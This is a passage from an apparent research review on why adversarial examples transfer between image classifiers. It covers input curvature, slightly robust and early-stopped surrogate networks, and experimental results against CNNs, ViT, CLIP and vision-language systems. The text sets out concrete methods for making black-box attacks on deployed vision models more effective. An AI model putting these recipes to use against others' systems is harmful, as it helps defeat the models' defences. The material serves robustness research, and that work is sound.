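Assuming that a clean image is a local minimum of the loss is strong, because the gradient there would be zero and FGSM could not attack the image at all. When the gradient is not zero, the extra loss can be as large as $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert+\varepsilon^2\lambda_{\max}/2$. If the gradient has length $\lVert g\rVert=1$ and the curvature is $\lambda_{\max}=4$, the gradient contributes 0.1 and the curvature 0.02 at a budget of $\varepsilon=0.1$, compared with 1 and 2 at a budget of $\varepsilon=1$. Slight adversarial training may therefore act mainly on the steepness of the loss. Reducing the steepness can still lower the curvature, because when a network's scores are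 linear, the curvature of the loss depends on the square of their slope.

The expansion also works only over distances at which the curvature stays roughly constant. Suppose the loss is minus the rippled feature and the image sits at the bottom of one of the loss's dips, a true local minimum. The formula predicts that a change of 0.03 could raise the loss by 0.9, but the true rise is at most 0.13. Training on the worst perturbed image would therefore barely penalize such ripples. The derivation explains why adversarial training should remove broad curvature, which matters across the whole training budget, but it leaves open what happens to finer roughness.

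### Curvature before and after adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 networks on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a range of $\ell_2$ budgets and three random seeds for each. They measured curvature as the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over images. It dropped steeply as the budget rose from zero and then levelled off, with very little variation between seeds.

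Most of the smoothing therefore happens at small budgets, where the term $\varepsilon^2/2$ in their derivation is smallest. This is possible if an ordinary network has so much curvature that even a light penalty removes most of it. The pressure to reduce steepness could also explain the early drop. Zhang and colleagues did not divide the eigenvalue by the size of the gradient, so some of the fall may reflect a shallower loss rather than a steadier gradient direction.

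Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked at the whole set of eigenvalues. They took ResNet-18 networks that had finished ordinary training on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and trained them further on adversarial images, for 20 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. Starting from a finished network let them isolate the effect of the adversarial images. At 100 random test images, they estimated how the Hessian acts on a direction $z$ by comparing gradients a short distance $h$ apart:

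$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla_xL(x+hz)-\nabla_xL(x)}{h}.$$

They kept $h$ well above zero because a very small $h$ would miss the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient. A larger $h$ can also miss curvature, since measurements like these describe smoothness at only one scale. On the rippled feature, for example, an $h$ of 0.031 spans exactly one ripple, so the estimated curvature is zero.

At the scale they chose, only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large in the original networks, and the extra training greatly reduced them. The gradient also became better aligned with the direction of greatest curvature, and on CIFAR-10 the average absolute cosine between the two rose from 0.43 to 0.90. As with the steep feature, curvature along the gradient mostly changes the gradient's length, so the remaining curvature probably turned the gradient less than its size suggests.

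Their attack results are a check that does not depend on eigenvalues. With a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the original network had 38.0% accuracy under single-step FGSM but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD, so recomputing the gradient at each step made the attack much stronger. The adversarially fine-tuned network had 61.0% and 56.9%, so the gradient at the clean image was already a good guide to the whole neighbourhood. This is close to the property that the smooth-surrogate hypothesis requires, at the perturbation sizes attackers use.

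### Smoothing a network to make it robust

Lower curvature might have been a side effect of adversarial training with no part in the robustness. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reversed the experiment: they smoothed ordinary networks directly and tested whether they became robust. Their method, curvature regularization (CURE), minimizes

$$L(x)+\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_xL(x+hz)-\nabla_xL(x)\rVert^2,$$

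where $z$ points along the signs of the input gradient and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The network never has to classify the shifted image $x+hz$ correctly. It only has to have nearly the same gradient there as at the clean image.

They applied CURE to two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks for 20 passes through the data and attacked them with 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255:

| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
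|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training. On SVHN, with a budget of 12/255, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with 33% for adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from effects beyond the second derivative, or from settings they had not fully tuned.

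A network can appear robust merely because its gradients mislead the attacker, as those of the rippled feature would. The team tested the WideResNet for this. Running PGD for 100 steps lowered accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that does not use the network's gradients left it at 44.5%. If misleading gradients had made the network appear robust, the gradient-free attack should have lowered accuracy more than PGD did, but it lowered it less.

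The CURE experiment is good evidence that smoothing a network makes it more robust. The claim about features requires the converse, that making a network robust makes it smoother, and the evidence for that is the curvature measurements on adversarially trained networks. CURE also does not fully separate curvature from steepness. It penalizes changes in the gradient along roughly the gradient's own direction, and in a network with linear scores, making the scores less steep can reduce those changes. However, the smoothing extended beyond the penalized direction. An estimate of total curvature, averaged over 100 random directions per image, fell during CURE training as accuracy under attack rose.

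### From networks back to features

These results all describe whole networks. To draw conclusions about robust features, we have to assume that adversarially trained networks rely on them, and that the features themselves, not some other effect of the training, make the loss smooth. *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (2022) points out that Ilyas and colleagues made the first assumption when they built their robust version of CIFAR-10. Springer and colleagues also state it cautiously, writing that robust networks "should rely primarily on robust features". This first assumption has some support, since ordinary training on the robust version of CIFAR-10 produced fairly robust networks.

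The second assumption is harder to check, because adversarial training changes what a network learns and penalizes curvature at the same time. A cleaner test would be to train two networks normally, one on the robust version of CIFAR-10 and one on the non-robust version, and compare their input curvature. Adversarial training would then not directly affect either network's loss, so a difference in smoothness would be easier to attribute to the features.

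Some newer work on curvature and robustness concerns a different kind of smoothness. For example, *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) examines how sharply a network's activation functions bend, but the Hessian it measures is taken with respect to the weights, so the paper bears on weight sharpness.

*Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (Harrington et al., 2023) measures something closer to features, namely how sharply a network's representation turns as the input moves through a sequence of video frames. The representation's path was only slightly straighter in a ResNet50 made less sensitive to image shifts than in a standard ResNet50. In an adversarially trained ResNet50, it was much straighter, even straighter than the sequence of input images. Training against stronger attacks straightened the path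 further, but higher test accuracy did not predict a straighter path.

This supports the claim about robust features only indirectly, because a straight path through a representation is not the same as a steady loss gradient. The kind of robustness also matters. Networks trained against small worst-case perturbations had smoother outputs, but networks that cope well with corrupted images did not have straighter paths, including the two that scored best on a version of ImageNet with altered textures.

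## Slightly robust surrogates

Increasing the perturbation budget in adversarial training smooths a network most when the budget is small. If the smooth-surrogate hypothesis is right, adversarial training with a small budget should therefore produce a better surrogate. In experiments it does, but raising the budget further eventually makes the surrogate worse, even though the network keeps getting smoother.

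### The training budget and the attack budget

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each training image. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst image nearby:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon_{\text{train}}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

For each batch of images, PGD searches for the perturbations $\delta$ that most increase the current network's loss. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed images. With a training budget $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ of zero, this is ordinary training. As the budget grows, perturbations can reverse more of the patterns in the images, so the network has to classify the images without them.

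In slight adversarial training, the training budget is far smaller than the perturbation budget of the later attack. An ImageNet network typically takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values. With values scaled from 0 to 1, an $\ell_2$ training budget of 0.1 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about a fifteenth of a colour level (1/255). An attack with a budget of 16/255 can change each value by 16 levels, for a total $\ell_2$ length of about 24. Training at 0.1 therefore gives a network almost no protection against attacks of the usual size.

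### Targeted attacks from slightly robust networks

Springer and colleagues used ResNet50 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with ten $\ell_2$ budgets, from 0 (ordinary training) to 5, including six between 0.01 and 0.5. They picked 1,000 images, each from a different class, and gave each a different wrong class as its target. Their 300-step attack moved along the signs of the gradient, as PGD does. It also randomly resized and cropped the image before each step, blurred the gradient, and used momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. The attack raised the network's logit (raw score) for the target class instead of lowering the cross-entropy loss for that class.

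With an attack budget of 16/255, the perturbed images reached the chosen class at these rates:

| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Average of eight convolutional networks | 43.2% | 72.6% | 57.4% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
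| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

CLIP is a transformer trained to match pictures with captions, so it differs from the surrogate in both architecture and training task. The attack success rate against it still rose from almost zero to more than 25%.

For every convolutional target, attacks succeeded most often when the surrogate's training budget was about 0.1, while ViT and CLIP were easier to attack from the surrogate trained at 1. The best training budget also depends on the attack. When the attack used cross-entropy instead of the logit, the surrogate trained at 1 beat the one trained at 0.1 on six of the eight convolutional networks and on ViT and CLIP.

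Slight adversarial training also helped untargeted attacks, and it helped on CIFAR-10, though by less. Targeted examples from the ordinary surrogate did not transfer to five convolutional networks that were themselves adversarially trained with a budget of 3, but success against these networks rose substantially as the surrogate's training budget increased.

Slightly robust surrogates have since become a common starting point for targeted attacks. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) uses a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of only 0.01, and reports significantly stronger transfer from them than from ordinary surrogates. With the ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the same logit attack still made Swin, another vision transformer, predict the chosen class only 23.2% of the time. The paper's method, which attacks parts of the image as well as the whole, raised this to 41.6%.

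### Overlapping features as an explanation

Springer and colleagues attribute their results to features rather than smoothness. They suggest that two ordinary networks share only a few features, some of them very easy to manipulate, while a slightly robust network shares many features with every ordinary network. A very robust network uses so few non-robust features that the overlap shrinks again.

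To test this, they compared the activations in each network's last internal layer, which they call its representation. They perturbed one image, within a budget of 16/255, until its representation in the surrogate was as close as possible to that of a second, unrelated image. They then gave both images to a target network and computed the cosine between the target's representations of them. A high cosine means the target, like the surrogate, now represents the two images similarly. They repeated this for 9,900 pairs of images per surrogate.

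| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 | Budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

The cosines are comparable only within a row, because some networks give fairly similar representations to any two images. Within a row, the cosines rise and fall at roughly the same training budgets as the targeted success rates, including the later peak for transformers. The gain therefore appears in the networks' representations as well as in their final classifications.

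However, the test doesn't rule out smoothness as the cause. The test is a transfer attack aimed at a representation instead of a class. If a smoother surrogate makes perturbations less specific to one network, it should raise these cosines too, even if it shares no more features with the target. Springer and colleagues did not measure the smoothness of their surrogates. They also present the loss of non-robust features at large training budgets only as a hypothesis.

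### Why transfer rises and then falls

Zhang and colleagues measured the smoothness of CIFAR-10 and ImageNette networks by tracking their curvature. They also recorded how well attacks transferred from these networks and how similar the networks' gradients were to those of ordinary targets. The $\ell_2$ training budgets ranged from 0.01 to 1 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.05 to 5 on ImageNette. On both datasets, transfer success rose at small budgets and fell at large ones. The best training budget varied with the dataset and the size of the attack.

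The next table averages their PGD results over four targets per dataset, for ordinary surrogates and for ones with a small training budget:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, slightly robust | ImageNette, ordinary | ImageNette, slightly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 55.2% | 57.0% | 11.3% | 16.6% |
| Untargeted, 8/255 | 81.1% | 86.9% | 27.1% | 58.1% |
| Untargeted, 16/255 | 93.8% | 96.8% | 59.1% | 97.1% |
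| Targeted, 4/255 | 21.6% | 24.5% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Targeted, 8/255 | 46.1% | 60.3% | 10.0% | 28.3% |
| Targeted, 16/255 | 63.7% | 78.2% | 33.3% | 89.1% |

Higher accuracy cannot explain the gains, because the slightly robust surrogates were marginally less accurate than the ordinary ones (94.3% versus 94.4% on CIFAR-10, and 96.0% versus 96.7% on ImageNette). Their advantage was small at an attack budget of 4/255. Slight adversarial training reduced the success rate of untargeted attacks against one CIFAR-10 target, DenseNet121, from 70.7% to 65.3% at that budget.

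The team's explanation for the rise and fall has three steps.

1. At small training budgets, curvature drops steeply while gradient similarity declines only a little, so transfer improves.
2. As the budget grows, the network is already so smooth that further training reduces its curvature very little.
3. Gradient similarity continues to decline. Its effect eventually outweighs the remaining gains in smoothness, and transfer gets worse.

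The researchers measured the curvature, the gradient similarity and the success rate, but they only conjecture that the first two cause the changes in the third. Adversarial training changes both properties at once, so the sweep cannot show how much either would affect the success rate on its own.

A strongly trained surrogate is also harder to fool, and a perturbation that fails on the surrogate is less likely to work elsewhere. This could account for part of the fall in transfer when the attack budget is small. It probably doesn't explain the fall that Springer and colleagues saw between training budgets of 0.1 and 1, because their attack could make changes more than 20 times the size of the larger budget. Something else about the surrogate must have become worse, and gradient similarity is a good candidate.

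The similarity measurements also help explain how slight adversarial training works. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradients of a ResNet18 and an ordinary VGG16 was 0.141 when the ResNet18 was ordinary and 0.139 when it was adversarially trained at a budget of 0.01. If slight adversarial training helped mainly by removing noise from the gradient at the clean image, this cosine should have risen, as it did when the ripple shrank in the earlier example, although a loss of shared features might have cancelled the rise. The simpler explanation is that the training doesn't improve the gradient's direction at the clean image, but keeps that direction useful over a longer distance. That would also explain why the advantage is small for small attacks.

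### Why gradient similarity might fall

Zhang and colleagues attribute the falling similarity to the images that adversarial training adds. Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible images, and many researchers picture them as lying on a surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than an image has colour values. An adversarial perturbation can push an image off this surface. A network trained on such images fits a different distribution from the one an ordinary target learned, and a larger perturbation budget in training allows a bigger difference.

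Their hypothesis is more general. Let $F$ be a surrogate trained on the same distribution as the target $G$, and $F'$ a surrogate trained on a different one. If the two distributions are far enough apart, then probably

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(g_{F'},g_G)\big]<\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(g_F,g_G)\big],$$

where the average is over images from the target's distribution.

The team tried four other ways of altering the training data or its labels, and most also lowered gradient similarity, which gives the general claim some support. The part about the manifold is more speculative, because the team did not measure how many perturbed training images had left the manifold, and they acknowledge that some adversarial examples stay on it. They also mention a simpler possibility, that training with a large budget leaves the network with a poorer fit to clean images.

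Adversarial training made a surrogate's gradients more like those of an adversarially trained target, as expected if a mismatch in training data lowers similarity. The average cosine similarity with the gradients of an adversarially trained VGG16 was 0.131 for an ordinary surrogate and 0.178 for the surrogate trained with a budget of 0.01. Attacks also transferred better when the surrogate was adversarially trained. Against a VGG16 trained with a budget of 0.05, untargeted attacks succeeded 22.5% of the time from an ordinary ResNet18 and 69.6% of the time from one trained in the same way as the target.

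These results fit the overlapping-features explanation equally well, since two adversarially trained networks should have stopped using many of the same fragile features. The two explanations may describe the same process. Training on perturbed images makes fragile features unreliable, so the network stops using them. Its gradient then no longer points towards changes in those features, although an ordinary target still depends on them.

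### Newer tests with more robust surrogates

Two newer studies seem to disagree about robust surrogates, but they used different training budgets and attacks from the earlier work:

| Study | Surrogate's adversarial training | Main attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues | $\ell_2$ budgets from 0.01 to 5 | Targeted, 8/255 to 24/255 |
| Zhang and colleagues | $\ell_2$ budgets from 0.01 to 1 (CIFAR-10) or 0.05 to 5 (ImageNette) | Untargeted and targeted, 4/255 to 16/255 |
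| *Defense That Attacks* | $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 |
| *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* | Public models with strong defenses | Untargeted, mainly 4/255 |

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 architectures and compared them with ordinary versions of the same networks. To measure transfer, they generated adversarial examples on four small architectures from 2,000 ImageNet images and tested them on eight larger ones. Their attack averages gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph and adds momentum.

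Adversarially trained surrogates were better against both kinds of target. They cut the average accuracy of ordinary targets to 26.6%, compared with 32.9% for ordinary surrogates. The difference was much larger against adversarially trained targets, whose accuracy fell to 13.2% with adversarially trained surrogates and 48.1% with ordinary ones. These figures include images that the target would have misclassified without an attack, which matters most for the adversarially trained networks. One of them, DenseNet201, was only 64.9% accurate on clean images.

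These surrogates were not slightly robust in the earlier sense, because changing every colour value by 2/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 3 on a standard ImageNet image. In the representation test by Springer and colleagues, the network trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 had lost most of its advantage, scoring above the ordinary surrogate on eight targets and below it on four. A modest advantage against ordinary targets and a large one against robust targets is therefore roughly what we would expect from their results, although the two norms are not strictly comparable.

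Awad and colleagues propose that adversarially trained networks rely on meaningful parts of an object that many other networks also use. In their example, the colour values that most influenced an adversarially trained DenseNet121 lay on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while those for the ordinary version lay on feather textures and patches of background. A few pictures can illustrate this idea but are not enough to establish it. The team also did not measure smoothness, so their results can't separate this explanation from the smoothness hypothesis.

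*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) challenges the way most of these studies test transfer. At 16/255, a perturbation may damage the image enough to cause mistakes even if the surrogate and the target have no weakness in common. The paper therefore prefers untargeted attacks at 4/255, or targeted ones at 16/255, and tests only on images that every network classifies correctly. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the strongest of seven attacks fooled three other ordinary networks 71.9% of the time at 16/255 but only 14.3% at 4/255.

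At 4/255, PGD on a robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 5.6% of the time, and PGD on the ordinary model fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time. The first result is weaker evidence against robust surrogates than it appears, because most of the perturbations failed even on the robust ResNet-50 itself, which PGD fooled only 32.2% of the time. The paper also gives no result for transfer between two ordinary ResNet-50s, which would be the natural comparison. With an ordinary surrogate, PGD fooled the three other architectures only 2.8% of the time on average.

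In the paper's tests on systems that answer questions about pictures, the success of a robust surrogate depended heavily on the attack budget. The systems differed only in the network that processes the picture, which was either CLIP or a robust version of it. Perturbations made with FARE, one of the robust versions, caused errors in the CLIP system 2.2% of the time at a budget of 4/255 and 31.0% of the time at 16/255. Attacking the CLIP system directly at 16/255 succeeded somewhat more often, at 39.6%.

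The earlier findings hold up well under one stricter test, targeted attacks, and less well under the other, a smaller perturbation budget. General damage to an image is unlikely to produce one particular wrong class, so the large targeted gains at 16/255 are good evidence that slightly robust surrogates improve transfer. At 4/255, Zhang and colleagues found average untargeted gains of only about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNette.

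Both newer studies found that robust networks share weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* labels each colour value by whether its gradient is positive, negative or close to zero, then compares the resulting maps between networks. The maps of different robust classifiers resembled each other, while those of two ordinary classifiers, or of an ordinary and a robust one, had almost nothing in common. Because the cut-off for "close to zero" is fixed, the maps reflect the size of the gradient as well as its direction. PGD examples made on one robust classifier fooled another 5.8% of the time on average at 4/255, and 37.2% at 16/255.

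The paper also finds that attacks transfer better from robust networks to ordinary ones than the other way round. It suggests that a robust network is sensitive to only a few compact regions of the image, and that an ordinary network is sensitive to those regions too. An ordinary surrogate is sensitive almost everywhere, so much of its perturbation falls in regions that do not affect a robust target.

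But more robustness does not reliably make a surrogate better. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under a strong direct attack and picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking. Across these ten, the correlation between robustness and transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack, and the paper concludes that robustness was not a significant factor. With only ten models, even a correlation of 0.5 could easily be chance. A linear correlation can also miss a pattern in which transfer rises and then falls as robustness increases. And because all ten models were already defended, the sample may have left out the small training budgets at which transfer improves.

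## Early stopping

Adversarial training multiplies the compute needed to train a surrogate. Early stopping reduces it, because the attacker uses a copy of the network saved before training was complete. Adversarial examples made on the early copy often transfer better than those made on the fully trained network, by a lot on CIFAR-10 and usually by less on ImageNet. Researchers first explained this by the order in which networks learn robust and non-robust features, and later by the shape of the training loss. The smooth-surrogate hypothesis can explain it only if the input gradient becomes rougher late in training.

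### How much early stopping helps

Gubri and colleagues compared ResNet-50 surrogates by attacking ten targets per dataset, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. They chose the stopping point using separate images and models, so the targets did not influence the choice.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10 success | ImageNet success | Training cost, CIFAR-10 | Training cost, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 56.06% | 17.81% | 1 | 1 |
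| Stopped early | 70.16% | 19.97% | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Slight adversarial training | 62.45% | 49.74% | 8 | 4 |

Early stopping was better than slight adversarial training on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it gained only two percentage points, while slight adversarial training gained 32.

Miller and Vosoughi found larger gains on ImageNet, using a perturbation budget of about 13/255 and an attack with momentum. Adversarial examples made on a fully trained DenseNet121 cut GoogLeNet's accuracy to 30.7%, and those made on a copy from earlier in training cut it to 18.2%. But with a MobileNetV2 surrogate, early stopping only lowered the accuracy from 34.3% to 33.6%. The larger budget may explain part of the difference between the studies, since roughness should matter more over longer distances, but the surrogates and attacks differed too.

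An attacker can find a good stopping point without access to the target. In Miller and Vosoughi's CIFAR-10 experiments, the best epoch (pass through the training data) at which to stop training a given surrogate was the same for every target, with all but one of the attacks. The attacker can therefore choose among saved copies of the surrogate by testing their adversarial examples on other models of their own.

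### Do networks learn robust features first?

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, attacked five networks using a ResNet18 at different stages of its training as the surrogate. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, transfer improved sharply in the early epochs and then gradually declined. They proposed that a network mainly learns robust features first and non-robust ones later. A surrogate from early in training would then rely more on robust features, which they expect to transfer better.

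Vikram Nitin proposed the same order in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Robust Features before Non-Robust* (2021). Chaoning Zhang and colleagues also proposed it in *Early Stop and Adversarial Training Yield Better Surrogate Model* (2021), and attributed poor transfer to "very non-robust features" in particular. In *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (2020), Wang and Horne had already reported a stage of training at which networks start to rely heavily on non-robust features to raise their accuracy.

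To observe the order directly, Benz and colleagues built a dataset in which robust and non-robust features indicate different classes. They took images from the robust version of CIFAR-10 and perturbed them to add non-robust features of a different class. A network's predictions on test images then showed which kind of feature it relied on. After a few epochs, a ResNet18's predictions matched the robust features about 80% of the time. That share then fell sharply, while agreement with the non-robust features rose slowly and eventually overtook it.

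This is good evidence that the network learned robust features first, but weaker evidence that networks forget them in ordinary training. In real photographs both kinds of feature usually indicate the same class, so a network can use one without giving up the other. The result also depended on batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations using their mean and spread across a batch of images. Without it, the network relied on robust features throughout training.

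The same team ran an experiment that comes close to testing whether robust features are smoother. They used standard training to fit ResNet18 networks to datasets with different mixes of features, then measured the average cosine between the input gradients before and after adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 2.5 colour levels. This average cosine is one minus the local variation defined earlier, so a higher value means a smoother network. It was above 0.9 for the network trained on the robust version of CIFAR-10. It eventually became very low for the network trained on adversarial images with random labels, whose useful features are mostly non-robust. The network trained on the non-robust version of CIFAR-10 fell in between.

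None of these networks was adversarially trained, so the differences must come from the data. The differences support the claim that robust features are smoother, and do so more directly than measurements on adversarially trained networks. However, the randomly labelled images were much harder to learn from. The network made no progress on them for about 25 epochs, and this difficulty could itself make the gradient rougher.

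Two networks' gradients can also align before either has learned any useful features. BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, trained two fully connected networks to tell cats from dogs and compared the directions of their adversarial perturbations. The average angle fell from almost 90° to less than 40° after a single training step, when both networks were still no more accurate than chance. BenShmuel counted an angle of 140° as 40°, so some of the perturbations may have pointed in roughly opposite directions. Similar gradients alone therefore don't prove that networks share robust features, although the best surrogates come from much later in training.

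### A test of the feature explanation

Gubri and colleagues tested whether early stopping works because non-robust features gradually replace robust ones. They trained ResNet-50 surrogates on the robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and used them to attack ordinary networks after every epoch. They also used an ordinary surrogate to attack networks trained on those two versions.

| Surrogate's training data | Target's training data | Expected change late in training | Result |
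|---|---|---|---|
| Robust version | Original | Transfer falls | Peaks early, then falls |
| Non-robust version | Original | Transfer rises | Peaks early, then falls |
| Original | Robust version | Transfer falls | Best at an early epoch |
| Original | Three non-robust datasets | Transfer rises | Best at the same early epoch |

The three non-robust datasets were the non-robust version of CIFAR-10 and the two sets of adversarial images, one with random labels and one with next-class labels. The team concluded that early copies represent both robust and non-robust features better than fully trained ones do, and rejected the feature explanation.

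The results for the surrogates trained on separated features are less decisive than they look, because the non-robust version of CIFAR-10 contains both robust and non-robust features. Benz and colleagues point out that its construction placed no limit on how far each image could change. Gubri and colleagues did not use the two sets of adversarial images as surrogate data because training on them was unstable.

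They did use the randomly labelled set and the next-class set to train targets, which makes that half of the test stronger. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that robust features in the randomly labelled set explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the accuracy that networks reach after training on it. The next-class set avoids this problem because a target trained on it has to use non-robust features to classify real images correctly. Even so, the early copy was still the better surrogate for such targets.

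But the conclusion also depends on the assumption that transfer success measures how many features two networks share. That assumption fails if the smooth-surrogate hypothesis is right, because adversarial examples made on a smoother, early copy of a network could fool a target more often than those made on the fully trained network, even if the early copy shares fewer non-robust features with the target.

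The test is therefore evidence against the idea that the order of learning is enough to explain early stopping. The order itself may still be right, and the dataset with conflicting features suggests that it is, at least for networks with batch normalization. The explanation based on very non-robust features is also still possible. A surrogate trained on non-robust data could learn moderately fragile features first and extremely fragile ones last, which would produce the early peak that Gubri and colleagues observed. To test this, researchers would need to measure fragility independently of transfer, because otherwise "very non-robust" may just mean "learned late and bad for transfer".

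### Why the learning rate matters

Most of these networks were trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each batch of images. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustments, and a common schedule cuts it by a factor of ten at fixed points. On CIFAR-10, Gubri and colleagues trained for 150 epochs and cut the rate after epochs 50 and 100. The best surrogate for each of the ten targets came from between epochs 51 and 55.

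They then trained five more surrogates, each with a single cut in the learning rate, at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. Transfer peaked just after the cut each time, although the peak was smaller for the cut at epoch 25 because the network was still in its initial phase of learning. With a constant learning rate, transfer levelled off without peaking. On ImageNet, where the cuts came at epochs 30 and 60, the copies that transferred best also came soon after a cut, except against the two vision transformers.

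Transfer therefore gets worse when training continues for a long time at a reduced learning rate, but long training is not harmful in itself. When Miller and Vosoughi raised and lowered the rate in cycles, transfer rose and fell in a matching pattern. Early stopping helped less with Adam, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

Gubri and colleagues explain the peak by picturing the training loss as a valley in the space of possible weights.

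1. At a high learning rate, each step is too large to settle, so the weights bounce from one side of the valley to the other.
2. After the cut, the smaller steps let the weights descend towards the valley floor, and transfer peaks.
3. As training continues, the weights sink into a deep, narrow hole. The network's representation becomes specific to that training run, and transfer declines.

They checked the first two stages by estimating whether each step overshot the lowest point in its direction. Steps overshot more before the cuts than after them. They also measured weight sharpness, using the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the loss's Hessian with respect to the weights. Both dropped abruptly at each cut and then slowly rose again.

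The feature explanation could fit these results if a network needs small steps to learn its most fragile features. A high learning rate would then keep the network from learning them, and lowering the rate would let it start. The experiment rules out only explanations based solely on the number of epochs.

### Does the input gradient become rougher?

The fall and rise of weight sharpness are only indirect evidence for the smooth-surrogate hypothesis. Miller and Vosoughi found more direct evidence by measuring input curvature on test images throughout the training of five architectures on CIFAR-10. In four of them, curvature had a local minimum at the epoch whose adversarial examples transferred best. The exception was MobileNetV2, which also benefited least from early stopping. All five networks had higher curvature at the end of training than at their best epoch.

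The team also tracked gradient similarity between each surrogate and target. The similarity jumped after epoch 30, when the learning rate fell and transfer improved, so either smoother gradients or better-aligned ones could have caused the improvement. The later decline in transfer is more informative because, in many pairs of networks, gradient similarity hardly fell after the best epoch, but curvature rose and transfer got worse.

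For MobileNetV2, which showed no dip in curvature, gradient similarity alone predicted the target's accuracy under attack almost perfectly, with correlations between −0.95 and −0.99. For the other surrogates, the correlations ranged from −0.53 to −0.84, leaving more variation that smoothness could explain.

Momentum helps an attack move past small peaks in the surrogate's loss, so it should help more when the surrogate is rough. Over the course of training, the benefit of adding momentum did increase with the surrogate's curvature, with an average correlation of 0.86. Momentum lowered a ResNet18's accuracy by a further seven percentage points when the surrogate was another, fully trained ResNet18, but made almost no difference when the surrogate was the best early copy.

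Miller and Vosoughi also fitted a regression that predicts the target's accuracy under attack from gradient similarity, its square, curvature and a separate constant for each surrogate architecture. It explained 68% of the variation, and both similarity and curvature were highly significant. Their significance is probably overstated, because copies saved a few epochs apart are nearly the same network and so aren't independent observations. The regression also can't show that curvature causes the difference in transfer.

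Some of the late rise in curvature could come from steeper losses on test images. This steepness does not affect the cosine that Benz and colleagues used. For a ResNet18 trained normally on CIFAR-10, the cosine declined during training, which means the gradient's direction became less steady. The general trend was the same for random noise and adversarial perturbations.

The cosine measures smoothness directly, so it supports the smooth-surrogate hypothesis without any assumption about features. The paper instead interprets a low cosine as a sign that the network relies on non-robust features. Smoothness can't be the only influence on transfer, though, because transfer improves in the early epochs while the cosine is already falling. A barely trained network may be very smooth, but it has learned little that the target also uses.

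Removing batch normalization had a similar effect to stopping early. It made the ResNet18's gradient steadier and raised the average success rate against six CIFAR-10 targets from 71.4% to 89.6%. Adversarial training kept the cosine close to 1 throughout training, with or without batch normalization. If early stopping helps by avoiding the roughness that develops late in training, it should do little for an adversarially trained surrogate. Miller and Vosoughi found no benefit from it when they used one robust ResNet18 to attack another.

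A gradual loss of smoothness also fits broader findings about SGD. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reports that SGD first learns an almost linear decision boundary and then more complex ones. Early stopping might therefore produce a smoother surrogate simply because the learned function is simpler, whatever features it uses.

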